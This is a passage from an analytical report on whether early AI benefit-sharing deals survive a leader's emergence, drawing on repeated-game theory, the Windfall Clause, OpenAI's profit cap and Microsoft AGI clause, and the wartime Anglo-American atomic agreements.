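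Farrell and Maskin generalise the example to other games. If the players are patient enough, an agreed pair of payoffs survives renegotiation when each side can punish the other in a way that leaves the cheat with less than its agreed payoff, however it responds, and the punisher with at least its own agreed payoff. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in the proof and repaired it by making the requirements slightly stricter.

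The requirement on the punisher limits how lopsided a deal can be. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that agree to restrict their output and share the profits. Such a deal is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets more than a ninth of the joint profit. If the firms compete on price instead, each needs almost a third. Suppose the smaller firm in the output deal has a 5 percent share. To push its profit below that level, the larger firm would have to produce so much that its own profit fell from 95 percent of the total to 69 percent or less. The larger firm would rather forgive, so the smaller firm can cheat without being punished. A sharing deal that leaves the trailing party a token share might fail in the same way, because the leader would lose more by punishing a breach than by tolerating it.

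### When the leader no longer needs the deal

Suppose one side becomes the leader, and its payoff when both cheat rises from 0 to *x* because it can do well alone. It then gives up more by doing penance, so it accepts a one-period penance only if δ is at least (1 + *x*)/3.

| Leader's payoff when both sides cheat | Smallest δ at which it accepts the penance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
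| 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 or more | none |

A milder penance would need somewhat less patience, but once *x* reaches 2, no punishment works. With *x* at 2.5, the leader can secure at least 2.5 in every period by cheating, whatever the trailing party does, compared with 2 under the deal. At a δ of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 20 to the leader and breaking it is worth 3 + 22.5 = 25.5, and the gap widens as patience increases. The leader would cheat even if the trailing party could commit to punishing it by cheating forever, so renegotiation does not cause the failure.

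The two sides can still make a different deal. Cooperation produces 4 units per period, and a patient leader will cooperate if payments from the trailing party raise the leader's share above 2.5. That leaves the trailing party less than 1.5, compared with the 2 it expected when it signed.

The prospect of a leader can also damage the deal before anyone leads. If both sides know that one will stop cooperating for good in period ten, neither can lose future cooperation by cheating in period nine, so both cheat then. The same reasoning applies to period eight, and so on back to the start. Uncertainty about the date prevents this. If in each period there is a probability *r* that a leader emerges and cooperation ends, the penance deters cheating as long as 3δ(1 − *r*) is at least 1. At a δ of 0.9, *r* can be as high as 63 percent. This assumes that cheating does not help a side become the leader,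 which is doubtful in an AI race.

### Treaties with many members

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the same test to treaties and concluded that they can do little better than no cooperation when many countries share a resource. A simpler model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) shows why, and includes the two-power example as a special case. Each country that cooperates bears a cost of 4 and provides a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. If two countries cooperate, each gets 6 − 4 = 2. If one of them cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 3 − 4 = −1.

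With three countries, full cooperation gives each a payoff of 9 − 4 = 5. Suppose one cheats and then does penance by cooperating alone. The two injured countries get 3 each during the penance, but would get 5 each if they forgave the cheat at once. All three would rather cancel the punishment, so the threat of it doesn't deter cheating.

Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, set out the general limit for very patient countries. Let *c* be the cost of cooperating, and let each cooperator add *d* to the payoff of a country that cooperates and *b* to that of a country that does not. In a treaty with *m* members, the injured members get *b* by punishing and *dm* − *c* by forgiving. They punish only if

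*b* > *dm* − *c*, or *m* < (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

In the example the limit is 7/3, so the treaty can have at most two members. The condition also caps what a treaty can achieve, because each member's gain from full cooperation, *dm* − *c*, must be smaller than *b*. If each country gives up 4 units by cooperating, a treaty among 200 countries is renegotiation-proof only if each country's cooperation is worth about 0.02 units to each of the others. The treaty then leaves each member about 0.02 units better off. Barrett concludes that the whole world can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small.

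Later work is less pessimistic. Asheim and Holtsmark (2008), in *Pareto-Efficient Climate Agreements Can Always Be Renegotiation-Proof*, found that an efficient agreement can pass the weak test if its members are patient enough. One way is to limit the number of countries that punish. In the three-country example, suppose one injured country stops cooperating during the penance while the other carries on. The punisher gets 6 and would get only 5 by forgiving, so it refuses to cancel the punishment. But the cheat and the bystander get only 2 each and would each gain 3 if the punisher forgave, so they could easily compensate it for the 1 it would lose. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their test is the right one for more than two players, because smaller groups could strike bargains of their own.

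Helland and Hovi also tested in a laboratory Barrett's predictions that more people cooperate when cooperation is more expensive and that group size does not affect how many cooperate. Neither prediction got much support. This casts doubt on Barrett's exact limits, though a laboratory group is a poor model of a conference of governments.

For AI, the limit matters most for terms that benefit everyone, such as a ceiling on dangerous systems, because nobody can exclude a cheat from the added safety. By contrast, when the parties share proceeds through a common fund, the other members can stop paying a cheat and divide its share among themselves, and they gain from doing so however many they are. This can punish a trailing party, but not a leader that holds the proceeds itself.

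### Growing in step

In the Forethought essay on early deals, Moorhouse proposes to turn the division of future resources into a repeated game. The two powers would grow while roughly keeping the balance they first agreed on. If one grew too fast or tried to grab more than its share, the other would retaliate. Cooperation could last if each side could observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single breach could be decisive, and both were patient. He compares this arrangement to the SALT and START treaties on nuclear weapons, which relied on satellites and, later, on-site inspections.

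Moorhouse also suggests that each power might keep a way of disabling the other's capabilities by sacrificing its own. This retaliation would hurt both sides, so both would gain by cancelling it. He recognises that retaliating may make no sense once the threat has failed to deter a breach, and he proposes automating it. Another solution is a penance. If the United States built a tenth more computing capacity than the agreed schedule allows, it would have to stop building until China was a tenth ahead, and then both would return to the schedule. China would want to enforce this because it would gain from it. But the penance shifts power towards China, so it works only while a lead of that size is harmless.

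Faster growth requires faster detection of cheating. Suppose one of two equal powers secretly doubles its strength twice as often as agreed, and its rival takes three months to notice. If the agreed rate is one doubling a year, the cheat is then 19 percent ahead. If it is one doubling a month, the cheat is eight times as strong as its rival. An inspection system good enough for missiles could therefore be far too slow during an intelligence explosion.

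Imperfect detection is less of a problem when little is at stake in a single breach. With the payoffs in the table and δ at 0.9, a one-period penance deters cheating if the rival has at least a 37 percent chance of noticing each breach. A ten-period penance, about the longest that a cheat would accept, lowers the required chance to 6 percent. A penance survives renegotiation because the injured side profits from it, but that profit also gives each side a reason to allege breaches that never happened. Both sides therefore need evidence that neither can fake.

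The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty addressed the danger of a decisive breach by limiting defences against nuclear missiles, so that each side stayed vulnerable and had less to gain from defecting. An AI deal would need something similar, because a breach can be tempting even when success is far from certain. Suppose cheating for one period gives a power some chance of a permanent lead worth 2.5 per period, and otherwise leads to the usual penance. At a δ of 0.9, cheating is worthwhile if that chance exceeds about 24 percent. If the lead is worth 20 per period, a chance of about 1 percent is enough.

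Patience, Moorhouse's remaining condition, makes a power care more about losing future cooperation, but also more about winning a permanent lead. If a lead is worth 2.5 per period, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 means cheating becomes worthwhile at a lower chance of winning that lead, under 4 percent instead of about 24 percent. Two governments that plan for the next century may therefore be worse partners in such a deal than two that plan only for the next decade.

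## How AI companies have rewritten their own sharing terms

Companies can sign contracts that courts enforce, so they don't have to rely on retaliation to make each other share. The most detailed proposal for such a contract in AI is *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues. Under it, AI firms would bind themselves now to give away part of their profits if AI later makes them richer than any company has ever been. The money would go to good causes around the world, not to the firm's rivals, but as in an early sharing deal, firms would have to sign before any of them expects to win.

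### A promise that is cheap to make early

O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative schedule in which a firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output. It owes 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that. When they wrote, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and no company had ever reached the third. A firm that made $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profits.

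Several details of the clause are meant to make evasion harder. The total owed rises smoothly, so a firm never reaches a threshold where it suddenly has reason to hide income. The small early payments create a record of complying, which makes it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The clause would also cover subsidiaries, so a firm could not avoid it by moving profits to a company that had not signed.

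Signing costs little because a windfall is unlikely. If a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, the promise would cost it about $649 million in present value at a 10 percent discount rate, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. Once the firm has won and the payments are due, the same payments cost about $4.9 trillion (own arithmetic), roughly 7,500 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall will be less willing to sign, which is why they call the project time-sensitive. A firm that has already signed will have the same reason to want to get out.

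In 2020, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a firm earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for a single year. If the people drafting it today had a budget of $10 million, the firm could outspend them by a million to one. Leike doubted that any court case had tested a spending ratio far above a thousand to one. He put the ratio below that even in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two campaigners who had almost no money.

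The $10 trillion figure is too high for the brackets above. With world output at $100 trillion, the firm would owe about $2.3 trillion, and it would not spend more than that to avoid paying. Legal spending also has diminishing returns, since a judge hears the same facts however many lawyers present them. But $2.3 trillion is still 230,000 times the drafters' budget, and a firm that rich could also lobby to change the law.

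Winning in court might not bring in much money either. For a broken promise, English courts award what the other side would have received, but they disregard losses they consider too speculative. A firm that broke the clause a few years before its windfall could argue that nobody knew then whether one would come. A court can instead order a firm to carry out its promise, but it may refuse if it thinks damages are enough. It will not enforce a promise of a pure gift this way, or make an order that would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party.

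This gives a signatory a reason to sell its technology early to a company that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the firm would gain nothing, because the sale price would count as profit. That holds if the price reflects the full windfall, but a firm that sold years earlier, for less than 1 percent of world output, would owe less than 1 percent of the price.

A winner could also offer to settle with the other party to the clause, a distributor that receives the money and passes it on. A distributor owed $488 billion a year, and facing decades of litigation to collect it, might accept $100 billion. The people who would have received the rest could not object, because they never signed anything.

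### When rivals would want the clause

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether self-interested firms would join such a clause, and whether the leader would later want to leave. In their model, each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Safety work slows a firm down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets somewhat less, such as 0.5.

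A leader with a small lead must skimp on safety to stay ahead. If a loser gets 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The clause makes winning less important, because winners and losers both get some value from what the donated money does. Suppose the winner pledges all its profits, and every firm values donated profits at 70 percent of profits it keeps. Each firm then gets 0.7 whoever wins, so no firm gains by cutting corners on safety.

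The firms would sign such a pledge before they knew who was ahead. In the paper's standard case, each of two firms has a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2. Racing without a clause is worth 0.58 to each firm, so both prefer the pledge, which is worth 0.7.

Once the lead is known, the leader wants to renegotiate. With a lead of 0.2, its payoff is 0.70 under the full pledge. It would get 0.80 if it pledged only 68 percent, still enough to make full safety its best choice. But the trailing firm's payoff would drop from 0.70 to 0.64, so it would refuse. Without a clause, the leader would get only 0.40 because of the risk of disaster, so it keeps the original terms. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms rarely wish to withdraw, and that an early Windfall Clause is therefore credible.

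Their own formulas support this only when the race is close, because the clause is much less credible once one firm is far ahead. A leader that is ahead by 0.5 or more can choose full safety without any clause, and its payoff is 1 if it leaves and 0.7 if it stays. A leader prefers to have no clause whenever its lead exceeds 0.35, which happens in about 68 percent of races (this report's calculation). If capabilities fell between 0 and 0.5 instead, the figure would be 9 percent.

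The trailing firm's refusal matters only if the leader needs its consent. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed, which could make the rivals parties to it. In the original design, each firm signs with a distributor, and a trailing firm cannot stop the leader and the distributor from changing their terms.

No leading AI developer has announced signing a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues did have one precedent from within the industry, OpenAI's limit on its investors' profits.

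### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors. Under the terms OpenAI (2019) announced, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. If an investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $4 billion.

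The investors signed documents accepting that OpenAI's mission came before their returns, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. But the nonprofit negotiated the cap with each investor separately, and OpenAI wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the blogger Alex Irpan (2020) asked how anyone could know that the limit would not become 1,000 times the investment. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would pass 1,000 times in the thirteenth year.

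OpenAI acted sooner, announcing a plan in May 2025 to remove the cap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that demand for AI tools was far greater than expected and that the company needed easier access to capital (Fortune, 2025). Investors had the most to gain from the change, and new ones could press for it by withholding their money. SoftBank's approval of $22.5 billion reportedly depended on the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025).

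The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025 and gave every owner the same ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to everything above the cap. In return, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether that was a good price depends on how large OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had entitled investors and employees to the first $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the nonprofit to the rest. The table compares the two claims, leaving out the warrant because OpenAI does not give its size.

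| Final value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's claim under the cap | Nonprofit's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

Under the new terms, the nonprofit gets more if OpenAI does moderately well and less if it does extraordinarily well. There is a reasonable argument for this trade. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, stresses that the nonprofit now has major resources before AGI arrives and has committed $25 billion, initially to health and to protecting society against AI risks. Under the cap, it might have waited many years to receive any money. But the cap was designed for the extraordinary cases. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which defends the nonprofit's safeguards, recalls Altman's remark in 2020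 that OpenAI might capture all the future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI later said that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft was paying for the research but would lose its rights to the results when they became most valuable.

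By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft could each obstruct something the other badly wanted. Only OpenAI could invoke the clause, which Fortune (2025) describes as a possible source of leverage, reporting that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft also had leverage. It had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly claimed about 49 percent of the profits, which complicated OpenAI's restructuring, according to The Decoder.

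Microsoft and OpenAI settled in stages. In the agreement that OpenAI (2025) published in October, Microsoft supported the recapitalisation and received a stake of about 27 percent in the new company, worth roughly $135 billion. Its licence to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but would face limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared.

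After October 2025, a verified declaration of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments. This arrangement lasted six months, until OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced in identical words on 27 April 2026 that the payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause from the 2019 announcement to that day.

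OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated because of OpenAI's plans with Amazon, a Microsoft rival. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. Microsoft feared that this would breach its own contract with OpenAI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the new terms themselves, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

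The table lists each term, including the cap on investors. The companies traded terms in packages and did not publish what they exchanged for each term, so the matching of concessions to terms in the third column is inferred.

| Term | Who wanted a change | What the other side got | After April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on investors' returns | Investors and OpenAI's managers | For the nonprofit, 26% of the shares and a warrant | Gone since October 2025 |
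| Microsoft's licence ends at AGI | Microsoft | Microsoft's support for the recapitalisation | Gone; licence runs to 2032 |
| Microsoft's first refusal on supplying computing power | OpenAI | A promise to buy $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services | Gone since October 2025 |
| Microsoft's exclusive licence and cloud rights | OpenAI | An end to Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, reportedly 20% of its sales of OpenAI models | Gone; new products still reach Microsoft's cloud first |
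| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% | Both | Payments no longer stop at AGI, but have a total cap | Survives to 2030 |
| Microsoft's shareholding | Neither, after October 2025 | – | Survives |

The new cap limits what OpenAI must pay Microsoft, which benefits OpenAI's shareholders, whereas the 2019 cap limited what investors could keep from the nonprofit. At the October 2025 shareholdings, each dollar of revenue share that OpenAI doesn't have to pay is worth about 27 cents to Microsoft as a shareholder and 26 cents to the Foundation (own arithmetic, before tax). This makes it easier for Microsoft to accept less as a creditor, since its equity gives it a lasting claim on the company's future value.

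### Bargaining power, money or a vague clause

These changes can look like a leader dropping the terms it accepted when it was weak. In 2019 OpenAI had about 100 employees and needed billions of dollars. By 2026 its outside option had improved because it had Amazon as an alternative, and Microsoft no longer had the exclusivity it had been able to demand earlier.

But Microsoft also gained a licence that outlasts AGI, stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales and kept its equity. OpenAI still depended on others. It wanted new terms largely because it needed money, which explains the end of the profit cap better than a lead in AI does. Who had to give something up depended on what each party could withhold. SoftBank could keep its $22.5 billion and Microsoft could hold up the restructuring, but the public, which stood to benefit from the cap, had no such leverage.

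The companies may also have rewritten the AGI clause because its trigger was hard to verify. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and no court could easily decide whether a system met that definition. The October panel was supposed to help, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that nobody had explained how it would work or which definition it would use. Dates are much easier to verify, so both companies could gain by replacing a trigger likely to cause a lawsuit with the dates 2030 and 2032, even if their bargaining power had not changed.

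The exclusivity term was reasonably clear, so vagueness cannot explain why Microsoft lost it. When OpenAI made its deal with Amazon, Microsoft believed the deal might break their contract, and it complained but did not sue. The amended agreement doesn't show how much Microsoft gave up by consenting. It gave up something valuable if its claim was strong, but much less if a court would have taken years or ruled for OpenAI. Microsoft also owned a large stake in OpenAI, so a lawsuit that scared off Amazon's $50 billion would have hurt its own investment.

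### Beneficiaries without a vote

Requiring consent to change a deal protects only the parties who must consent. The AGI clause excluded the most powerful systems from Microsoft's commercial rights so that OpenAI could use them for its mission of benefiting all of humanity. Only OpenAI and Microsoft had to agree to remove the clause, and they made their concessions to each other. Everyone else gained only what reaches them through the OpenAI Foundation's shares.

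A promise made to nobody in particular is even weaker, because the company can drop it without a rival's agreement. In 2019 OpenAI said it would go as far as merging with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. It left any clear offer of help out of its 2026 principles.

The nonprofit had a vote on the profit cap, but seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board without a vote, and another director was to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. OpenAI notes that the board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously. That is some protection, but unanimity means less when nearly all the voters are responsible for both sides of the bargain.

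In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities on behalf of the public, which is too large and loosely defined to bargain for itself. But officials do not always press the public's claim. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

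OpenAI first planned to separate the business completely from the nonprofit. It dropped that plan in May 2025, attributing the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The talks lasted nearly a year, and Taylor credits them with several further changes. Under the final structure, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. Its safety committee, which Kolter chairs, oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI. Particle News' *OpenAI Finalizes Shift to Public-Benefit Company as Microsoft Takes 27% Stake*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the two attorneys general declined to oppose the deal after negotiating commitments on governance and safety.

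These terms concern control more than money. The May 2025 plan that kept the nonprofit in charge also removed the profit cap, and the attorneys general did not stop this. The public kept an institution that can refuse future changes but lost its claim to everything above the cap. Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen thought even the control was worth little. He said the existing arrangement had already failed the nonprofit's mission and that OpenAI had rushed risky technologies to market since November 2023, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). Not For Private Gain treated the nonprofit's control as a critical safeguard. Both can be right, because a veto protects outsiders only if its holders are willing to use it against a deal that would enrich their own company.

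## Sharing deals between states and investors after one side gained the upper hand

Unlike OpenAI and Microsoft, Britain and the United States could not go to court to enforce their agreement to share work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Between 1941 and 1958 the lead passed from Britain to the United States, and the Americans stopped keeping some of their promises, negotiated their way out of others and kept a few.

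### Britain waits and loses its lead

In a July 1941 report, a British committee code-named MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that it might be ready in about two years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report helped the American effort begin to make real progress. On 11 October President Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill to suggest that the two countries coordinate their programmes or even run them jointly.

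Churchill took about two months to send a polite reply. His advisers worried that the Americans, who were not yet at war, would let the secret out. Robert Norris, a biographer of General Leslie Groves, who headed the American project, calls the British attitude of 1940 to 1942 condescending (in a passage he quotes in a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*). The British believed their own project was better, and they behaved like the favourite in Moorhouse's model, which waits for its leverage to grow.

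Britain's leverage in its atomic partnership with the United States shrank. In June 1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share everything, but they did not write it down, so the Americans running the project could be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be (International Churchill Society, 2013). A month later Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British work, warned Churchill that this work was "a dwindling asset" and that he wanted a merger while Britain still had something to contribute.

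By the end of that year the United States was moving from research to building factories. On 14 December James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific overseers, wrote to his colleague Vannevar Bush that the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to win the current war. He argued that Britain was not producing any material for a bomb, so telling it how would not help the war effort. In response, Canada might withhold heavy water, which some reactors need, and that would be a nuisance. Losing Canadian uranium ore as well would be more serious until the Americans were sure of their own supply. Conant thought the United States could manage without both, and that there would be "no unfairness to the British in this procedure".

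Roosevelt approved the restrictions before the end of the month. In February, Churchill (1943) complained in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)* that the American War Department was asking for news of British experiments while refusing to share any of its own. To build its own plants, Britain would have had to take labour and steel from the rest of its war effort.

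### What Roosevelt promised

Churchill bypassed the officials, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement (text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Scientists working on the same part of the project would exchange information fully. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian had to approve special arrangements for sharing information about large plants. Even then, this information could be shared only if doing so helped to finish the project as early as possible.

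Norris points out that this last condition allowed Groves to withhold information. According to Wellerstein, British access to Hanford, where the Americans produced plutonium, was limited almost entirely to one visit by James Chadwick. But British scientists also worked at Los Alamos, where they helped design the bomb and learned a good deal about plutonium, and nobody could take that knowledge back afterwards.

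The fourth clause of the Quebec Agreement comes closest to dividing the proceeds, and it let the leader, the United States, decide the division. Churchill gave up any claim to the post-war industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair, in exchange for a place in the wartime project.

Roosevelt and Churchill went further in September 1944, when they initialled a short note, or aide-mémoire, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. Under it, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". (The typed heading is dated 18 September, corrected by hand to the 19th.) On paper, this term was ideal for a trailing party because the leader could not end the collaboration alone.

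In practice the promise depended on Roosevelt. *Bush's Memo of Conference* records that the president's remarks about collaborating with Britain after the war were very general "but went very far", and that they disturbed Bush and Conant. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the note, according to the editors' notes to Churchill's covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it.

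### The information stops

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". Within months they disagreed about what it meant. The fullest account of the dispute is *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy.

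Britain had decided to build its own reactors to make plutonium and asked for American designs. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, argued that Britain was entitled to help because it had voluntarily given up such projects at home during the war. A power that slows its own AI programme in return for a later share is in the same position. Truman answered that the memorandum covered only basic science. He wrote that nobody had told him it meant helping to build plants, and that he had not signed it with that understanding.

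Truman's reading had some basis in the Quebec Agreement, which treated plants separately from research, but the 1945 memorandum made no such distinction. Congress soon made the dispute moot by passing the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It became law on 1 August 1946 and barred most exchanges of atomic information with other countries, including Britain.

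### Britain sells its veto and most of its ore

The Americans still cooperated with Britain on uranium supply after pulling back elsewhere. In 1944 the two governments had set up a joint trust to buy uranium outside their own territories, and the best ore came from the Belgian Congo. In July 1946 they agreed to split new ore equally. Britain's programme was too small to use its half, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. Attlee complained to Truman that the United States cooperated over raw materials, where it gained most, but held back where Britain would gain.

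By November 1947 Britain had 3,250 tons of uranium. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* describes a meeting at which Under Secretary of State Robert Lovett told two senators that he wanted the British to give up their veto over the bomb, ship most of their uranium to Canada, and send future ore to North America except for what their own industry needed. Senator Arthur Vandenberg thought this a sound basis for talks. He added that if Lovett failed, he would propose conditions on long-term American aid to Britain under the Marshall Plan.

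On 7 January 1948 the three governments agreed to a modus vivendi that cancelled all but four of their atomic agreements with one another. The Quebec Agreement was among those cancelled. The United States would receive all the Congo's ore for two years and could draw on Britain's spare stock if it needed more. The minutes and text are in Gullion (1948), *Foreign Policy Aspects of United States Development of Atomic Energy*.

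Britain's allowance to the end of 1949 was 2,030 tons, made up of 600 for two reactors, 770 in processing and 660 in reserve. If its stock was still 3,250 tons, it could spare about 1,220, just under six months of American needs (own calculation). Most of the extra ore for the Americans therefore had to come from Britain's half of the Congo's output. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told the senators that without the deal some of the commission's operations would have had to close.

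In return, Britain received an exchange of information in nine areas, but only as far as each country's laws allowed, so the McMahon Act remained unchanged. Britain was also freed from the clause that had let an American president decide its commercial rights. Vandenberg congratulated the State Department on getting more than he had thought possible.

| Term | What the United States needed from Britain | What happened to it |
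|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Nothing, since it could simply stop | Restricted in December 1942, partly restored in 1943, mostly ended in 1946; nine areas from 1948 |
| Consent before using the bomb | Agreement to remove the obligation | Britain consented to its use on Japan in 1945; cancelled in 1948 |
| Commercial benefits on the president's terms | Nothing | Cancelled in 1948, to Britain's advantage |
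| Joint control of uranium ore | Continuing cooperation and access to the stock in Britain | Survived, but the equal split became an allocation that favoured the United States |

The 1948 deal was formally a renegotiation, since Britain agreed to it, and it met the Hyde Park condition that only a joint agreement could end the collaboration. But the Americans had been withholding information for over a year, so Britain gave up a promise they were no longer keeping. Britain's veto over using the bomb was somewhat different, because the Americans had not used one without asking. A State Department note on the decision to bomb Japan cites the veto clause as the reason they needed British agreement.

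The way the settlement was recorded suggests that the American need for ore mattered more than the legal objection. In April 1946 the British proposed recording new terms in the minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. The American members objected that the United Nations Charter would still require them to report the change, and that publicity could damage the talks on international control of atomic energy. In January 1948, short of ore, they recorded the modus vivendi in the committee's minutes. The talks had made little progress by then, so the Americans may also have worried less about publicity.

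Britain did not hold out for more because it depended on American money, as Vandenberg's threat made plain, and hoped that goodwill would bring more information. At the meeting where the three governments accepted the new terms, the British ambassador spoke of "a new and hopeful chapter". Britain also had another option, which was to develop atomic weapons itself. On 19 March, ten weeks after the meeting, its embassy told the State Department that it had been doing so since the beginning of 1947.

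### Secrecy and spies

One explanation for this history is that the leader no longer needed its partner. Another is that most of the people who broke the promises did not know about them. The Quebec Agreement stayed secret for years, and the command paper listed in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) dates from 1954. Congress passed the McMahon Act without having seen the agreement, and Senator McMahon later told Churchill that the act would not have existed if Congress had known about it.

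McMahon's remark may be too generous to Congress. When Vandenberg and his colleague Bourke Hickenlooper learned of the agreement, they wanted the British veto removed and did not ask to restore Britain's lost access to information. Still, secrecy helps explain why the promise was broken so easily in 1946, since an unpublished agreement that the Senate had never approved had no defenders outside a handful of offices.

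Fear of spies also played a part. In early 1946, while Congress was debating the bill, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May confessed to passing on atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos with the British delegation, confessed in January 1950, and talks about a closer partnership collapsed. Conant had given secrecy as his reason for excluding Britain, and Wellerstein thinks Fuchs proved him right. Another Soviet agent was Donald Maclean, the British diplomat who served as a secretary to the Combined Policy Committee in 1948 and brought the news of the British weapons programme.

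The spy cases do more to explain why cooperation took so long to recover than why it broke down. Conant proposed to cut Britain off more than three years before the first of these cases became public, when the United States had begun to build on a scale Britain could not match. Arneson records that American officials also doubted the wisdom of helping to build plutonium reactors in a country that would be so exposed in another war.

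### Return to partnership in 1958

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. Its first fully successful hydrogen bomb test came on 8 November 1957, after several attempts earlier that year. In July 1958 Congress amended the law to allow the United States to share weapon designs with an ally that had made substantial progress of its own, a condition only Britain met. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day, and it is still in force.

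The hydrogen bomb was only part of the reason Britain obtained what the wartime promises had failed to secure. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later, President Eisenhower told Prime Minister Harold Macmillan that he would ask Congress to change the law. Britain's successful hydrogen bomb test was still two weeks away, though its earlier tests that year had already persuaded many people that it had the weapon. Eisenhower had thought for years that the United States had treated Britain badly. Sputnik gave him an argument that Congress would accept, and Britain's weapons met the condition that Congress then set.

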